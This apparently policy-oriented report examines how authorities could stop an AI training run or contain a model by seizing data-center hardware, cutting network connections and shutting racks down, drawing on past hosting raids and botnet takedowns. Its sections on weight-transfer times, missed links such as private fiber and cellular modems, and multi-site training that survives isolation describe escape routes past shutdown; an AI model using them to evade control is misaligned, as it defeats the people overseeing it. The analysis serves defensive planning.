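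A hosting company can divide one of Nvidia's recent data center GPUs among as many as seven users, while a large AI training run can spread one customer across hundreds of racks. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, keeps the best list of which processors belong to the run. That list changes when the scheduler replaces a failed processor with a spare.

The cloud provider or the developer usually controls the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, and the building's operator may never see it. To stop one run in a shared AI data center, officers would need an up-to-date list from the scheduler of which machines the run is using. Without it, they would have to choose between leaving some of the run's processors working and shutting down other customers' jobs.

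### One enclosure, sixteen servers

The FBI's 2011 raid on equipment belonging to DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, is a well-known example of officers taking too much. DigitalOne had about ten staff and leased space in a data center in Reston, Virginia. Agents arrived at 1:15 a.m. on June 21, according to *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (Kopytoff, 2011). Federal warrants do not normally allow searches at that hour, so a judge had presumably given special permission.

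DigitalOne had no employees on site, and its team in Switzerland assumed the outage was a technical fault. Three hours after the raid began, the data center operator told them about it and gave them an agent's name and telephone number. DigitalOne's chief executive then told a customer that the agents had taken three enclosures and everything plugged into them. He said they had wanted only one client but had taken servers used by "tens of clients."

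He also said that DigitalOne had supplied all the information needed to identify the servers behind a specific internet address. It isn't clear when the company did this, since its staff learned of the raid only after it had started. He guessed that the agents had thought one enclosure was one server.

DigitalOne used blade servers, which are thin computers that slide side by side into a shared metal enclosure. The enclosure supplies them all with power, cooling and network connections, and someone who had never seen one could easily mistake it for a single large machine. Agents who recognized the design could have pulled out the target's blades and left the rest running.

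The outage affected many companies besides the suspect. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* reported that the websites of 120 other companies were still down 35 hours later, according to DigitalOne. Most of DigitalOne's customers were hosting providers with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers, so the number of affected sites may have been far higher. DigitalOne's own website and customer support also went down.

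The disruption to each customer depended largely on whether it had machines elsewhere. Curbed, a network of blogs about property and restaurants, was offline all day. The bookmarking site Pinboard switched to a backup server and turned off some features. Instapaper, a service for saving articles to read later, lost one server and ran a little more slowly.

Within a week, DigitalOne said the agents had taken less than it first reported. On June 27, an update to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011) relayed an email from DigitalOne's chief executive to Marco Arment, the founder of Instapaper. The chief executive wrote that the agents had taken only one enclosure, which contained 16 blade servers. These included Arment's leased server, but his two hard drives were in a separate storage enclosure that the agents left behind. Arment had mistakenly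 written days earlier that the FBI now had nearly all of Instapaper's data.

The correction reduces the amount of hardware seized, but not necessarily the number of victims. Sixteen servers could support 120 companies if about eight companies shared each server. Other machines may have stopped because the agents disconnected something those machines depended on, which would fit DigitalOne's complaint that it could not restart its own servers.

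Nearly all of these figures come from DigitalOne, which had an interest in blaming the FBI, and the FBI did not respond to Kopytoff's request for comment. The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz (2011), in *Instapaper raid*, asked the FBI for the warrant and an inventory of the seized items, but the FBI told him it could find no records about DigitalOne.

Even the purpose of the raid is uncertain. Kopytoff quoted an unnamed official about an investigation of the hacking group Lulz Security. Swartz connected the raid to an operation against sellers of fake security software, in which the FBI said it had seized 22 servers in the United States. If Swartz was right, the enclosure in Reston could account for 16 of the 22.

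### The Dallas raid and its neighbors

Two years earlier, on April 2, 2009, the FBI had taken much more when it searched Core IP Networks, which housed customers' servers in a downtown Dallas office building. Matthew Simpson, its chief executive, told customers that the FBI had taken all of their equipment. He said nearly 50 businesses had lost their email and data, and warned that emergency calls could be affected because many of his customers were telephone companies.

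The FBI was investigating an alleged fraud against AT&T, Verizon and other telecommunications companies. Agents had searched another Texas hosting company, Crydon Technology, three weeks earlier in the same investigation. Its owner said they took about 220 servers, along with network equipment and power strips.

An FBI spokesman defended the scale of the removals by arguing that the machines were interconnected, so evidence about one company could be on another company's equipment. But this argument would justify emptying almost any data center, since nearly every machine in one is connected to others. It was stronger in Dallas than in most places because investigators suspected the people running the site, and officers can hardly rely on a suspect's records to identify which servers are unrelated to the case. A jury later convicted Simpson of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and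 an appeals court upheld that conviction in 2014.

Liquid Motors, a customer that managed online inventory for hundreds of car dealers, had lost both its servers and its backup tapes. The next day, it asked a federal judge for a temporary restraining order to get them back. The judge refused because the servers might contain evidence, even though nobody had accused the company of a crime. The FBI said it would provide copies of the data.

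Copies were a reasonable compromise, but they came too late to prevent the outage, and Liquid Motors still needed machines to run its software. Its backups were in the same building as its servers, so officers took both in one search. Pinboard's owner avoided that outcome in 2011 by having a second server elsewhere.

### When the machines are somewhere else

Officers can also search the address a hosting company advertises and find no servers to seize. The people behind CyberBunker had earlier owned a bunker in the Netherlands, where they claimed to keep customers' servers. Guido Blaauw, whose company bought the bunker in 2011, told Krebs on Security that it had contained no servers since a fire in 2002. The servers were actually in Amsterdam.

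A more recent case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. US authorities have been investigating whether it helped China obtain Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, November 16, 2026) reported that Indonesian police had searched the local subsidiary's premises earlier that year, at the FBI's request, to trace chips that Megaspeed had bought.

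The report relied on a senior Indonesian official who asked not to be named. He said the officers found server racks but no GPUs, and the racks looked as if nobody had ever unpacked or used them. He alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed companies bought had probably gone to Indonesia. Investigators believed much of it had then gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

Indonesia's national police chief contradicted this account the next day. He confirmed that the FBI had asked for a search but said that none had taken place (Yunizar, 2026, *Kapolri Akui Ada Permintaan dari FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed*). Another article from the same day, *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026), reported that a senior minister had acknowledged the search, but it quoted the minister as saying only that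 the authorities were looking into the matter and could not yet prove anything.

The only evidence for the search is therefore the account of one anonymous official, and the head of the police has publicly denied that it happened. Both men could be telling the truth if officers visited the site and looked around without formally searching it. That would also explain how the official described the racks in some detail.

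The subsidiary would have been hard to find in any case, and a warrant for its registered address might have led officers only to a few desks. The address was on the fifth floor of an office building in South Jakarta, but Soeriaatmadja found the subsidiary was not on the tenant list. A receptionist said it worked out of the office of MettaDC, a data center operator. An employee there said Megaspeed also rented space in a third company's facility, in an industrial estate about 45 kilometers east of Jakarta.

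Racks are weak evidence that a site has ever done any computing, because they are inexpensive compared with the processors, which are easier to ship separately. Electricity bills would be a better guide for investigators choosing where to search, since working GPUs use a lot of power and a rack still in its packaging uses none. Customs and delivery records could then help establish whether the chips ever arrived.

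### Two seizures in autumn 2026

Dutch police were more selective on October 27, 2026, when they removed about 50 servers from a data center in Limburg province. The servers belonged to another alleged bulletproof hoster, whose customers were suspected of cyberattacks, phishing and distributing child sexual abuse material. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* that the authorities had not disclosed the location because the building also housed lawful servers.

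No outage among the lawful customers is publicly known, which is encouraging, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to connect a complaint with the raid. The police said they had obtained information about more than 3,000 of the hosting company's customers. It is not yet clear whether they can identify more of them than German investigators did after CyberBunker.

A week later, on November 3, police in several countries acted against a company in Cyprus and Israel that had allegedly supplied fraudulent investment websites to criminal call centers. They searched 17 locations, arrested seven people and seized more than 100 servers, according to *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud* (Markovic, 2026). Estimated losses exceed €4 million, and there are potential victims in at least 50 countries.

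Investigators took four years to reach those servers. The case began in 2022, when a German couple could not withdraw money from an online trading platform. *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Investigation* (Muncaster, 2026) describes searches in Belgium and Latvia that September, which produced two arrests and evidence against seven other people. In May 2025, police carried out eight simultaneous searches in Albania, Cyprus and Israel. Evidence from those searches led them to the company.

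It is unclear whether police seized all the machines. *International investment fraud scheme dismantled*, the announcement by Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, mentions the "shutdown" of over 100 servers, while the press reports call it a seizure. A photograph from Europol, the EU's police agency, shows seized servers, so police took at least some. They may have had others switched off in place, particularly if the company rented machines from uninvolved hosts.

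### The raids compared

The table leaves out Megaupload and the single server that Amsterdam police took in October 2026. The largest of these seizures involved only hundreds of servers. "None reported" means only that published accounts don't mention force or affected customers.

| Raid | Force used | Servers | Removed or copied | Uninvolved customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core IP Networks, Dallas, 2009 | None reported | No published total; all customers' equipment, according to the company | Removed, with copies promised to one customer | Nearly 50 businesses, according to the company |
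| DigitalOne, Reston, 2011 | None reported | 16 in one enclosure; the company first claimed three enclosures | Removed | About 120 companies, many with customers of their own |
| CyberBunker, Traben-Trarbach, 2019 | Over 600 police, including a tactical unit | About 200 in early reports, about 400 in later ones | Removed | None reported; police considered the whole site criminal |
| Megaspeed, Indonesia, 2026 (police chief denies a search) | None reported | None, only racks | Nothing to remove | None reported |
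| Alleged bulletproof hoster, Limburg, October 2026 | None reported | About 50 | Removed | None reported, although lawful servers were in the same building |
| Investment fraud network, several countries, November 2026 | Searches at 17 locations and seven arrests | Over 100 | At least some removed; others possibly shut down in place | None reported |

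## How is a data center cut off from outside networks?

Cutting off a data center requires closing every connection between its machines and outside networks, and several companies usually control those connections. They can unplug cables at the site or change settings elsewhere so that other networks stop delivering traffic to it. Internet companies and US courts cut off three criminal operations in these ways between 2008 and 2011, and spam fell immediately. In two of the three cases it soon returned because the spammers found other connections. Disconnecting an AI site would not necessarily stop a training run, which can continue without an outside connection if its data is on site.

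### From a server to the rest of the internet

When a server sends a file to a computer in another city, it splits the file into packets, each marked with the numerical addresses of its sender and destination. A packet goes first to a switch in or near the same rack, then to larger switches that connect the building's racks. Because its destination is outside the site, these switches pass it to a border router, which connects the site's network to outside networks. A cable then carries it to the meet-me room, where a short patch cable called a cross-connect joins the site's line to a carrier's. The carrier's fiber leads out of the building, often to an exchange some kilometers away, where a transit provider's router sends the packet on.

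| Where to close the path | Who can do it | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Anyone with its administrator password | One machine's traffic |
| Rack and building switches | The owner of the network equipment, often the hosting company or cloud provider | Traffic for a rack or a hall, possibly including traffic between its machines |
| Border router | The same company, on site or remotely | Outside traffic for every machine behind that router |
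| Meet-me room | The colocation operator's technicians | One link for each cable they unplug |
| Carrier's fiber | The carrier, from its own end | Everything on that fiber, perhaps including other customers' traffic |
| Transit provider's router | The transit provider, remotely | The traffic that this provider carries for the site |

Cutting the connection close to the server affects few other users, but officials need the tenant's help or good records to do it. Farther from the server, the operator or a carrier can cut it without logging in to anything. If one tenant of a colocation facility is under suspicion, its cross-connects are probably the best place to start. The operator usually bills for each one, so it has a list, and unplugging them leaves the other tenants online. On a campus that a technology company built for itself, the company owns the routers and perhaps some of the fiber,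 so outsiders can switch off less.

### Unplugging a cable or withdrawing a route

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, since no central map shows where each address is. The neighbors pass the announcement on, each adding its own identifying number, until routers around the world have at least one route, a chain of networks that leads to those addresses.

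If a site's only transit provider stops announcing the site's addresses to other networks, routers elsewhere delete the route, normally within minutes. The cables stay plugged in and the machines keep running, but packets addressed to them can't reach them. Network engineers saw this happen to McColo, a hosting company in California, in November 2008. *McColo* (Kuenzler, 2008), a message to their mailing list, included a listing that showed the company's network with one remaining upstream neighbor, the Swedish carrier Telia, and the words "NOT Announced."

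A provider can withdraw a route remotely, even from another continent, and restore it just as easily. Unplugging a cable requires someone in the building but is more thorough, because withdrawing a route mainly blocks incoming packets. Routers forward packets by destination, so a machine whose route has been withdrawn can still send packets out if its link is live. Ordinary file transfers would fail because the sender waits for replies, but a program written to send data one way would not need them. The transit provider can block outgoing packets too by switching off the site's port or discarding every packet from the site.

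If a company holds its own block of addresses and one provider withdraws the route to it, any other provider that agrees to carry the company's traffic can announce the same block the next day.

### Connections that are easy to miss

Large sites bring in fiber at two or more points so that one accidental cut during digging cannot take them offline. The second entrance may be on the far side of the building, with a different carrier and its own meet-me room. Officials who disconnect the cables in one room and see the website go down could easily assume the site is cut off when the second entrance may still connect it.

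Private links between a company's own sites are harder to find. They run over fiber the company owns or leases, and their traffic never crosses the public internet, so withdrawing a route doesn't affect them. A machine in a building that is otherwise cut off could use such a link to reach the internet through a sister site. In a colocation facility, a tenant may have a similar cable to a neighboring tenant that has its own transit provider.

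Administrators often run out-of-band management over a separate carrier or a cellular modem. A satellite terminal needs only a view of the sky. Cellular and satellite links do not pass through the meet-me room or appear on the operator's list of cross-connects. Suppliers of cooling equipment, cameras and door locks may also have their own remote connections. Before cutting those, officials should ask whether anyone off-site is using them to monitor the cooling water temperature.

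Facebook accidentally cut off its own data centers on October 4, 2021, when a faulty command during maintenance disconnected the backbone network between them. Its out-of-band network also failed, so engineers had to travel to the sites, where security measures slowed them down. Its services were down for about six hours. Closing all of a site's normal connections may therefore lock out people officials want to keep in touch with, including an engineer who was ready to halt a computation remotely.

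### Two providers drop McColo

McColo rented out servers in San Jose, and its customers included the operators of several botnets. A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software, usually without their owners' knowledge, and controlled from a few servers. Complaints to McColo had not worked. According to Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), the Washington Post showed the results of its own investigation to McColo's two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both withdrew their services, which disconnected McColo from the internet on November 11, 2008.

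McColo's transit providers did not need a court order to disconnect it because their contracts allowed them to. The security company FireEye attributed the disconnection to breaches of the providers' terms of use, according to eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies*. When a transit provider wants to be rid of a customer, dropping it altogether is often easier to defend than filtering selected traffic, which requires knowing what the traffic is.

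Reported drops in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organization, measured a drop of about 60% in attempted deliveries. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* suggests that the lowest figures came from people who counted only the spam that had already passed their first filters. Clayton's measurements support that explanation. He studied seven weeks of incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. But one filter, which rejected messages to nonexistent addresses, caught as many as 900,000 a day before the disconnection and only about 50,000 afterward, so anyone who counted only the mail that passed it would have missed most of the change.

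McColo came back online on Saturday, November 15. Spamhaus says McColo found a bandwidth reseller that connected it to Telia's network in San Jose, where McColo's servers still were, but a news report quoted in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* describes a backup arrangement that McColo already had. The accounts also differ on whether the connection lasted a few hours or about 12 hours. *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet* (Kirk, 2008) reports that Telia cut the connection after complaints.

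The site was back online for only half a day in the two weeks after the disconnection, but that was long enough for some spammers to move. FireEye's researchers watched infected computers in the Rustock botnet receive new instructions to report to a server in Russia, and estimated that thousands had probably switched. By November 26, spam was back to two thirds of its old level, according to Scoop's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008). An analyst quoted there thought spam had taken that long to recover only because botnet owners needed time to find a new host.

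### The order against 3FN

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sought a similar result in court. It accused Pricewert, which traded as 3FN, of recruiting criminals as customers and hosting their botnet controllers, spyware and child pornography. Pricewert used shell companies and mail drops, and its managers were abroad, so the FTC focused on the American companies that kept it connected.

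The *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009), issued on June 2 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave separate instructions to the data centers and upstream providers serving 3FN. Data centers had to disconnect 3FN's machines from the internet "and all other networks," secure the area around them and suspend 3FN's access credentials. Upstream providers had to deny 3FN a connection, suspend the addresses they had assigned to it and not reassign them. None of the companies could tell 3FN beforehand. Agents could enter the companies' premises to deliver the order and check compliance, which is more than a restraining order usually allows.

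The words "all other networks" would matter a great deal at an AI site because they cover private fiber to a sister campus. The order also at least partly closed the gap that McColo had used, because any provider that learned of the order and kept serving 3FN would be violating it.

The companies complied, and 3FN's machines at three data centers in San Jose went offline, according to a later order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pricewert LLC et al* (2010). Spam fell by only 15%, and SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam* reported that it was back to normal about a week later. The main botnet affected, Cutwail, had control servers at other hosts. A security company quoted in InternetNews' *Botnet Blight* said that Cutwail recovered within hours and that spammers had learned from McColo to keep a backup. Spamhaus reported a slower recovery, with one variant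 of Cutwail at only about a quarter of its former volume by June 9. Both accounts could be right if other variants recovered faster, but in either case, completely isolating 3FN did not fully cut off the botnet.

Lawful customers lost their websites too, and they began contacting the court within three days. One, Suren Ter-Saakov, said he was losing thousands of dollars a day. On June 15 the court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) put an independent firm in control of the servers, with $25,000 from the FTC to start work. Customers who wanted their files had to certify that they owned them, had no other copy, knew of nothing harmful in them and would pay for the copying.

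Fifty-nine customers filed claims, and by January 2010 all but three had their data. The receiver was about $31,000 short by the end of October, but 3FN's customers still fared far better than Megaupload's users, who had nobody to apply to. This arrangement would be harder to copy for a cloud provider with a million customers. In May 2010 the FTC (2010) announced that the court had made the ban permanent and ordered the sale of 3FN's assets.

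### Closing Rustock's servers and addresses together

Rustock recovered from McColo's closure and grew into the world's most active source of spam, with perhaps a million infected computers. Its software contained the IP addresses of its control servers, so taking over domain names alone would not have stopped it. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) describes how a single operation dealt with this by seizing servers and blocking their addresses.

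Microsoft brought a civil suit in federal court in Seattle and needed legal grounds to seize hardware from hosting companies that it did not accuse of anything. Its lawyer, Richard Boscovich, told Krebs on Security (2011) that he had relied on the Lanham Act, the US trademark law, which lets a court order the seizure of counterfeit goods without warning and hold a hearing some days later. Trademark owners had long used it against fake handbags. Boscovich argued that the control servers would contain spam templates that misused the trademarks of Microsoft and the drug company Pfizer. A FireEye researcher told The Register's *RUSTOCK TAKEDOWN* (2011) that no earlier case law supported the idea. Microsoft also alleged violations of the federal anti-spam law.

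Microsoft's *Initial Revelations and Results of the Rustock Takedown* explains that the company asked for secrecy because the operators would have moved to new addresses if they had known. There was recent reason to worry. In 2010, 68 control servers of another criminal network were shut down, but CBS News reported that they were soon back through a new provider. Traffic to them had jumped the weekend before the shutdown, which suggested that their owners knew about it in advance.

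On March 16, 2011, two US marshals, two forensic examiners and a Microsoft lawyer arrived at Wholesale Internet, a hosting company in Kansas City, to help shut down a botnet. A court order let them take hard drives and control parts of the company's network, and anyone who interfered risked arrest. Similar teams went to other hosts, and together they took servers from five companies in seven cities while upstream providers cut off the servers' IP addresses. Dutch police helped with the servers abroad, Microsoft took over more than 1,500 domain names that the botnet might use to recover, and China's computer emergency team blocked the registration of others.

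Rustock's output fell to practically nothing at 14:45 GMT. An anti-spam activist told Krebs on Security (2011) that it normally sent one to two thousand emails a second and was now sending one or two. The infected computers kept sending requests for instructions, from about 1.7 million internet addresses in the first week, but the requests went to machines that Microsoft controlled.

Unlike McColo's customers, Rustock's operators did not regain control of their botnet. By September the number of infected addresses had dropped by 74%, according to Microsoft (2011), although that was mostly because people had cleaned or replaced their computers. SC Magazine's *Microsoft wins Rustock civil case, passes evidence to FBI* reported that the judge then ordered the botnet's domain names and addresses disabled for two years.

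The FireEye researcher thought closing the servers one at a time would have failed, because the operators could have moved control as each one went offline. The evidence from McColo and 3FN supports him. But closing them all at once took about six months of planning, and 35 days passed between Microsoft's court filing and the raids. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, objected to treating a hard drive like a counterfeit handbag, since a drive may contain a lot of data unrelated to the case.

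### How well do the legal tools fit?

Colgan and colleagues think compelled disconnection could fail because it depends on many private companies, because one missed network path could leave the data center connected, or because the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both.

McColo's weekend on Telia's network supports the point that a cutoff can miss a path. The number of companies involved looks more manageable, since McColo had two transit providers and 3FN's machines were in three data centers. Even Rustock's dispersed servers were taken offline together, though this took months of preparation, and nobody would have that time in an emergency.

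The orders themselves have some precedent. In E-Commerce Times' *FTC Pulls Plug on Vile ISP*, an FTC lawyer called the 3FN order a relatively simple procedure and said it was the agency's first against an internet provider. The Justice Department later used a restraining order in its 2017 case against Peter Levashov, a Russian accused of running a botnet. The government relied on statutes about fraud and illegal interception, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*.

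However, few have contested such an order. Pricewert never answered the FTC's complaint, and Rustock's operators did not attend their hearing. Two of 3FN's customers tried to join the FTC's case, claiming that the disconnection was an unlawful seizure and a taking of property without compensation. The judge refused but gave them a right to comment on later steps. He did not decide their constitutional claims.

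An AI developer with good lawyers would raise those claims on the first day, and its transit provider might also object to taking part. The judge in the 3FN case held that any company that kept serving 3FN after receiving the order was acting together with it and was therefore bound by the order. A carrier could reply that it carries traffic for all its customers without acting together with any of them. No one in San Jose made that argument, so the question remains open.

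Colgan and colleagues are more convincing when they call the powers ill-suited, at least for a training run that breaks no law. The cases against 3FN, Rustock and Levashov all depended on alleged wrongdoing. The FTC's power comes closest to fitting. A business practice can be unfair under the FTC Act if it is merely likely to cause consumers substantial injury, and the agency can seek an order against a company that is about to break the law. The FTC does not have to prove criminal intent, which could help against a firm whose AI agent is breaking into hospitals without anyone having intended it. To use this power against a training run, the FTC would have to persuade a judge to accept a forecast about a model that does not exist yet, and the developer would argue that the model's likely benefits outweigh the risk.

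Voluntary disconnection avoids these difficulties. McColo's providers disconnected it under their contracts as soon as they believed the evidence, and a carrier might do the same if shown proof that a customer's AI agent was attacking hospitals. It would be less likely to disconnect a large AI developer because of a disputed prediction.

### What happens to a training run inside?

Spam stopped quickly because botnets depend on outside connections. Most of the traffic in a training run, however, moves between processors in the same building, over the internal switches. If the training data and checkpoints are on local storage, closing the border routers does not interrupt the computation.

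How long a training run could continue in isolation depends on how well it tolerates faults. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. At that rate, an isolated run might continue for a couple of weeks before someone had to intervene. A run on 100,000 processors would have faults more often, but someone could be in the building to fix them.

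Some training runs would stop sooner because they rely on outside connections. A developer may stream training data from elsewhere, or use an outside service to check passwords and software licenses. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, can involve live websites or tools on other companies' machines. A developer that expected isolation could bring most of these resources on site.

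Training runs that span several sites are more vulnerable to network isolation. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once, and in November 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated fiber network that joins AI campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can share a job. In the standard method, each group of processors works on different examples, and all the groups combine their corrections to the weights before any of them takes the next step. If officials isolated one of three equal sites, the whole run would stall because the other two would be waiting for its corrections.

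The stall might be short, because the developer could restart from the last checkpoint on the two remaining sites. With a third less capacity, work that would have taken another 30 days would take about 45. Each site would normally hold a complete copy of the weights, so the developer would still have the model after one was cut off.

Researchers are also reducing how often sites need to communicate. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. In a test with eight groups, this required 500 times less communication than the standard method, with similar results. A version from January 2025 spreads each exchange over time, so slower links are enough. With this approach, if one site were cut off, it could keep training its own copy, and the other sites could continue without it, provided the developer's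 software allowed for that. To stop the run by cutting cables, officials would have to isolate every site and would still need somebody inside each building to halt the machines.

### How fast could the weights leave?

Isolation is arguably more useful when officials want to keep a model from spreading, but they have very little time to act. A model with 2 trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, a full copy could leave the data center in 320 seconds.

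| Speed of the link | Time to send 4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second, a good cellular connection | 3.7 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.9 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| 400 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

These are best cases for the sender because they assume that the link is otherwise idle, nothing has to be sent twice, and storage at both ends can keep up. A real transfer would take longer, but large sites have many links and can use them in parallel.

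During its brief return, McColo sent data to Russia at up to 15 megabytes per second, according to the security company Trend Micro. At that peak rate, it would have sent about 650 gigabytes in 12 hours. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry that much in 52 seconds.

Officials therefore have to close the fast links almost simultaneously. If technicians unplug one carrier's cable and then walk to the second meet-me room, the first cut serves as a warning, and a complete copy of the weights could leave over the remaining link before they get there. It would be safer for people in both rooms and engineers at the transit providers to act on one signal. A forgotten cellular modem is less urgent because it would need days to move the weights, but it could still carry instructions to a program inside, and those instructions may be only a few thousand bytes long.

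A site could make the timing of a cutoff less critical by limiting outgoing traffic in advance. Text needs so little bandwidth that a limit of 1 gigabit per second would still allow tens of thousands of conversations at once, while copying a 4-terabyte model would take almost nine hours. The limit would be impractical for a site that produces video or shares a training run with other sites, unless the operator exempted that traffic and monitored it separately.

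## What can a seizure do to the hardware?

Officers can usually shut down and restart AI equipment without damaging it if they follow the maker's instructions. Even a sudden power cut is probably more likely to destroy unsaved work than to damage the chips. Moving the equipment is riskier, because a current AI rack weighs about 1.5 metric tons and has coolant running through it. Backup batteries can also start fires. In September 2025, a fire that began during work on a backup battery at a South Korean government data center destroyed 96 computer systems. Under US law, owners often bear the loss if a search damages their machines.

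### How an AI rack differs from the servers of 2012

A typical rented server in 2012 was a self-contained machine cooled by its own fans. An officer could shut it down, unplug a few cables and carry it out while the servers around it kept running. A whole rack of such servers commonly drew about 4 or 5 kilowatts, according to Uptime Institute's *Rack densification* (2024). The 2011 average was lower, at 2.4 kilowatts, according to an Uptime survey relayed by Raritan, a power equipment maker.

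The GB300 NVL72, an NVIDIA design that several companies build and sell, draws at least 26 times as much power. HPE's specifications, revised in September 2026, list 132 kilowatts in normal operation and peaks of about 155. The rack weighs about 3,300 pounds (1,500 kilograms) with its coolant and stands on less than 0.7 square meters of floor. Movers would have to check that every floor panel, ramp and elevator on the way out could bear that load.

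The rack works as one machine, with 18 compute trays that hold 72 GPUs and nine switch trays that connect them. The previous version, the GB200, has the same layout. In that version, more than 5,000 copper cables run through four cartridges at the back, and a metal bar rated for 1,400 amps distributes the power. The connectors press against the frame with a combined force of 6,000 pounds, so the designers added over 100 pounds of steel to strengthen it (NVIDIA, 2024).

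Liquid carries away about 90% of the GB300's heat, according to Lenovo, which sells its own version. Pumps must move 59 liters a minute through the rack if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and three times as much if it arrives at 45°C. The pumps sit in a separate cooling unit, which in HPE's model serves up to eight racks. An officer who switched off the wrong unit could therefore stop as many as 576 GPUs, some of which might belong to another customer.

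The next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, went into production in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* reported that one rack can draw more than 200 kilowatts. The rack is entirely liquid-cooled. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a power bar rated for 5,000 amps.

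### An orderly shutdown

The user guide that NVIDIA (2025) published for the GB200 covers startup, shutdown and restart. Together with ordinary practice for training runs, it suggests this sequence for a seizure:

1. The developer's staff stop new jobs and have the training software save a checkpoint. Software may write the checkpoint to drives inside the trays first and copy it to shared storage later, so they wait for the copy to finish.
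2. Technicians tell each compute tray to shut down. The operating system then closes its programs properly before the power goes off.
3. They turn off the switch trays and then the power shelves, which convert the building's supply for the rack. They wait three to five minutes for stored charge to drain away.
4. They keep the coolant moving until the processors are off and have cooled. If the rack is staying where it is, the coolant can stay in it.

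Officers can still do most of this without the developer. An operator that has the management passwords can send the shutdown command, but the training software may not save its work first.

To restart a rack, technicians turn on the power shelves, then the switch trays, then the compute trays. The waits that NVIDIA prescribes for a full restart total 12 to 14 minutes, including the time for the charge to drain. Staff must also set up the switches again, check that every link between GPUs is active and reset any GPU that fails the test. They can work on many racks in parallel. The developer then reloads the checkpoint.

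Officers who leave the machines in place also have to make sure the machines stay off. Pressing the power button leaves standby power running, so someone with the right password can still turn a tray on through the management network. An administrator can also set a tray to start by itself whenever power returns. Padlocking the circuit breaker in the off position would prevent all of this.

### Cutting the power without warning

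A sudden power cut loses unsaved work and the contents of volatile memory, but it is less likely to ruin the racks. NVIDIA itself prescribes sudden cuts in some situations. The full restart in its guide begins by cutting the supply to every power shelf. Under its instructions for linking racks to a building's control system, the equipment should cut the power at once and close the coolant valves in both directions if sensors find a leak in a rack. NVIDIA presumably expects most racks to survive such a shutdown.

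Some hardware may still fail, because electronic parts expand and contract as they heat and cool, and a weak joint may break during a restart. If, for illustration, one GPU in a thousand failed, a site with 100,000 would need 100 replacements. Operators already plan for failures in ordinary use, and Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to at least 2% of those in service.

Stopping the coolant while the processors are still running would be a worse mistake. Modern processors slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, which should prevent most permanent damage, but officers would still have heated the equipment and caused an uncontrolled shutdown for no benefit.

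### Documented damage and feared damage

Some of these risks have caused serious losses at named sites, while others rest mainly on the makers' warnings and on engineering judgment.

| Damage | What is documented | What is feared |
|---|---|---|
| Failure after a power cut | Operators keep spare trays for routine faults | Many failures at once when a large site restarts |
| Coolant leak | NVIDIA builds in sensors and automatic cutoffs | Officers pull a hose badly and shut down a whole row |
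| Broken optical links | Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run | Many links fail after officers unplug and reconnect them |
| Harm in transport | Makers set limits on temperature and handling | Coolant freezes, or shocks loosen connectors |
| Battery fire | Daejeon, 2025 | The same accident during a seizure |
| Disks damaged by fire-suppression gas | Bucharest, 2016 | Officers set off the gas by accident |

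Liquid cooling systems can leak, according to NVIDIA's *Leak Detection*, so sensors check for liquid in the trays, around the racks and along the building's pipes. If they detect a leak affecting a row, NVIDIA's instructions are to cut power to every rack in it and stop the row's cooling unit. A small spill in one customer's rack could therefore shut down neighboring racks that the liquid never touched.

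Optical links are the most tedious problem. Copper cables connect the GPUs inside a GB300 rack, but each compute tray also has four fast network ports that connect outside the rack. That makes 72 connections per rack, many of them optical fiber, not counting storage or management cables. A sharp bend in a fiber or dust on its end can spoil a link. Plugging a cable into the wrong port can do as much harm as breaking it, so officers who remove a rack should photograph and label every connection.

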